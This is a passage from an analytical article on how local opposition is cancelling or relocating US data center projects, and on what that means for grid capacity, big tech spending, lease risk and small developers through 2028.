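Moving to another site can delay a project by a year or two, because the developer has to obtain land, power and zoning again. The new site may have a weaker grid connection or be farther from skilled workers, but it may also be better, as Tract's second site in Arizona seems to have been.

Delays can add up to a national shortage even if every canceled project eventually moves elsewhere. The cancellations Heatmap counted in 2026 came to about 12 GW a year, assuming $29 billion per gigawatt. If cancellations continued at that rate and each project opened elsewhere 18 months late, the country would eventually be short about 18 GW at any given time. If only a quarter of the canceled projects would otherwise have been built, the shortage would be 4.5 GW. That is about half of what developers completed in the United States in 2025, enough to matter but not to stop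 the boom.

Relocation also changes who lives near the data center. A developer that screens sites for opposition will tend to build where residents are less organized, though they may mind the data center just as much.

### Can the industry absorb the cost?

So far, the largest companies have been able to work around local opposition. In May, Lichtenberg described a blocked permit as "a routing problem, not a stop sign" for these companies, and their spending has grown since. A few million dollars in lost deposits and legal fees is trivial to Google, and so is a $110 million benefits package if it gets a campus approved a year sooner.

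However, the four biggest spenders have less spare cash than they used to. Fitzgerald calculates that they had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past 12 months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They can borrow the difference, but then they need their data centers to start earning on time.

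Leases carry a similar risk. Lichtenberg reported that the three largest companies had $379 billion in leases that hadn't yet begun, each of which depends on a particular site opening on schedule. In October, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion, or about 3 percent, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald doesn't say why they were late, so the delay can't be attributed to local opposition.

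Small developers are more vulnerable to local opposition. JLL reports that lenders charge about 2 to 3 percentage points more when a project's tenant lacks a strong credit rating, which adds $20 to $30 million a year on a $1 billion loan. A developer borrowing on those terms may not survive a two-year zoning fight that would have little effect on a large technology company. Opposition could therefore increase the largest companies' share of the industry.

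The real estate firm JLL now calls community acceptance the "defining challenge" of the next phase of growth. JLL earns money by finding sites and tenants, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's hostility. The best argument that opposition will become a real limit on construction is that developers are running out of easy places to build. In August, JLL named Ohio and West Texas among the "build-friendly" markets. By the end of November, several Ohio cities had voted to ban data centers, and Texas had stopped approving new grid connections and elected a governor who had promised a moratorium.

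A shortage of approved sites probably won't affect national construction much before 2028, unless governments also stop projects already under way. Goldman Sachs expects US developers to complete about 36 GW in 2027, so the 66 GW under construction across North America should keep builders busy until some time in 2028. After that, they will need the sites that local governments were refusing in 2026. If power and equipment are easier to get by then, this shortage could hold back construction for the first time.
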